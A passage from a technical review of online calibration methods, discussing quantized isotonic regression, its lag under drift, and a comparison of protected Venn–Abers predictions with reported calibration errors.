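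Computing time is a smaller obstacle. *A Log-Linear Time Sequential Optimal Calibration Algorithm for Quantized Isotonic L2 Regression* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2022) restricts the map to a fixed set of output values, such as whole percentages. The algorithm stores the pooled blocks in a tree, so a new case changes only a few branches. The time per update grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, and each update produces exactly the same map as a full refit.

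This exactness is a disadvantage under drift. The map gives every case since the start equal weight, so it lags as windowed Platt scaling does. Suppose the event's frequency at some score rises from 10% to 20% after 10,000 cases at that score. After another 10,000, the average over all 20,000 is still only 15%. Gokcesu and Gokcesu do not provide a way to remove old cases and report no experiments.

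Petej's comparison comes closest to testing an isotonic method. It applies protection to Venn–Abers predictions, the variant of isotonic regression that fits the map twice for each new case. The average calibration error was 0.010 on the bank and credit datasets and 0.019 on churn and fetal, almost as low as that of the best method in the table. The published figures for bank and credit are identical for each of the three classifiers, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

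In this combination, the isotonic part provides a flexible shape and the betting algorithm adjusts it with a few simple curves. This resembles fitting the shape of a calibration map on a long window and its intercept on a short one. The comparison does not include Venn–Abers without protection, so it is unclear how much of the low error came from updating after every outcome. Protecting the uncorrected model gave errors of 0.033 and 0.056, which suggests that the flexible shape mattered a great deal.
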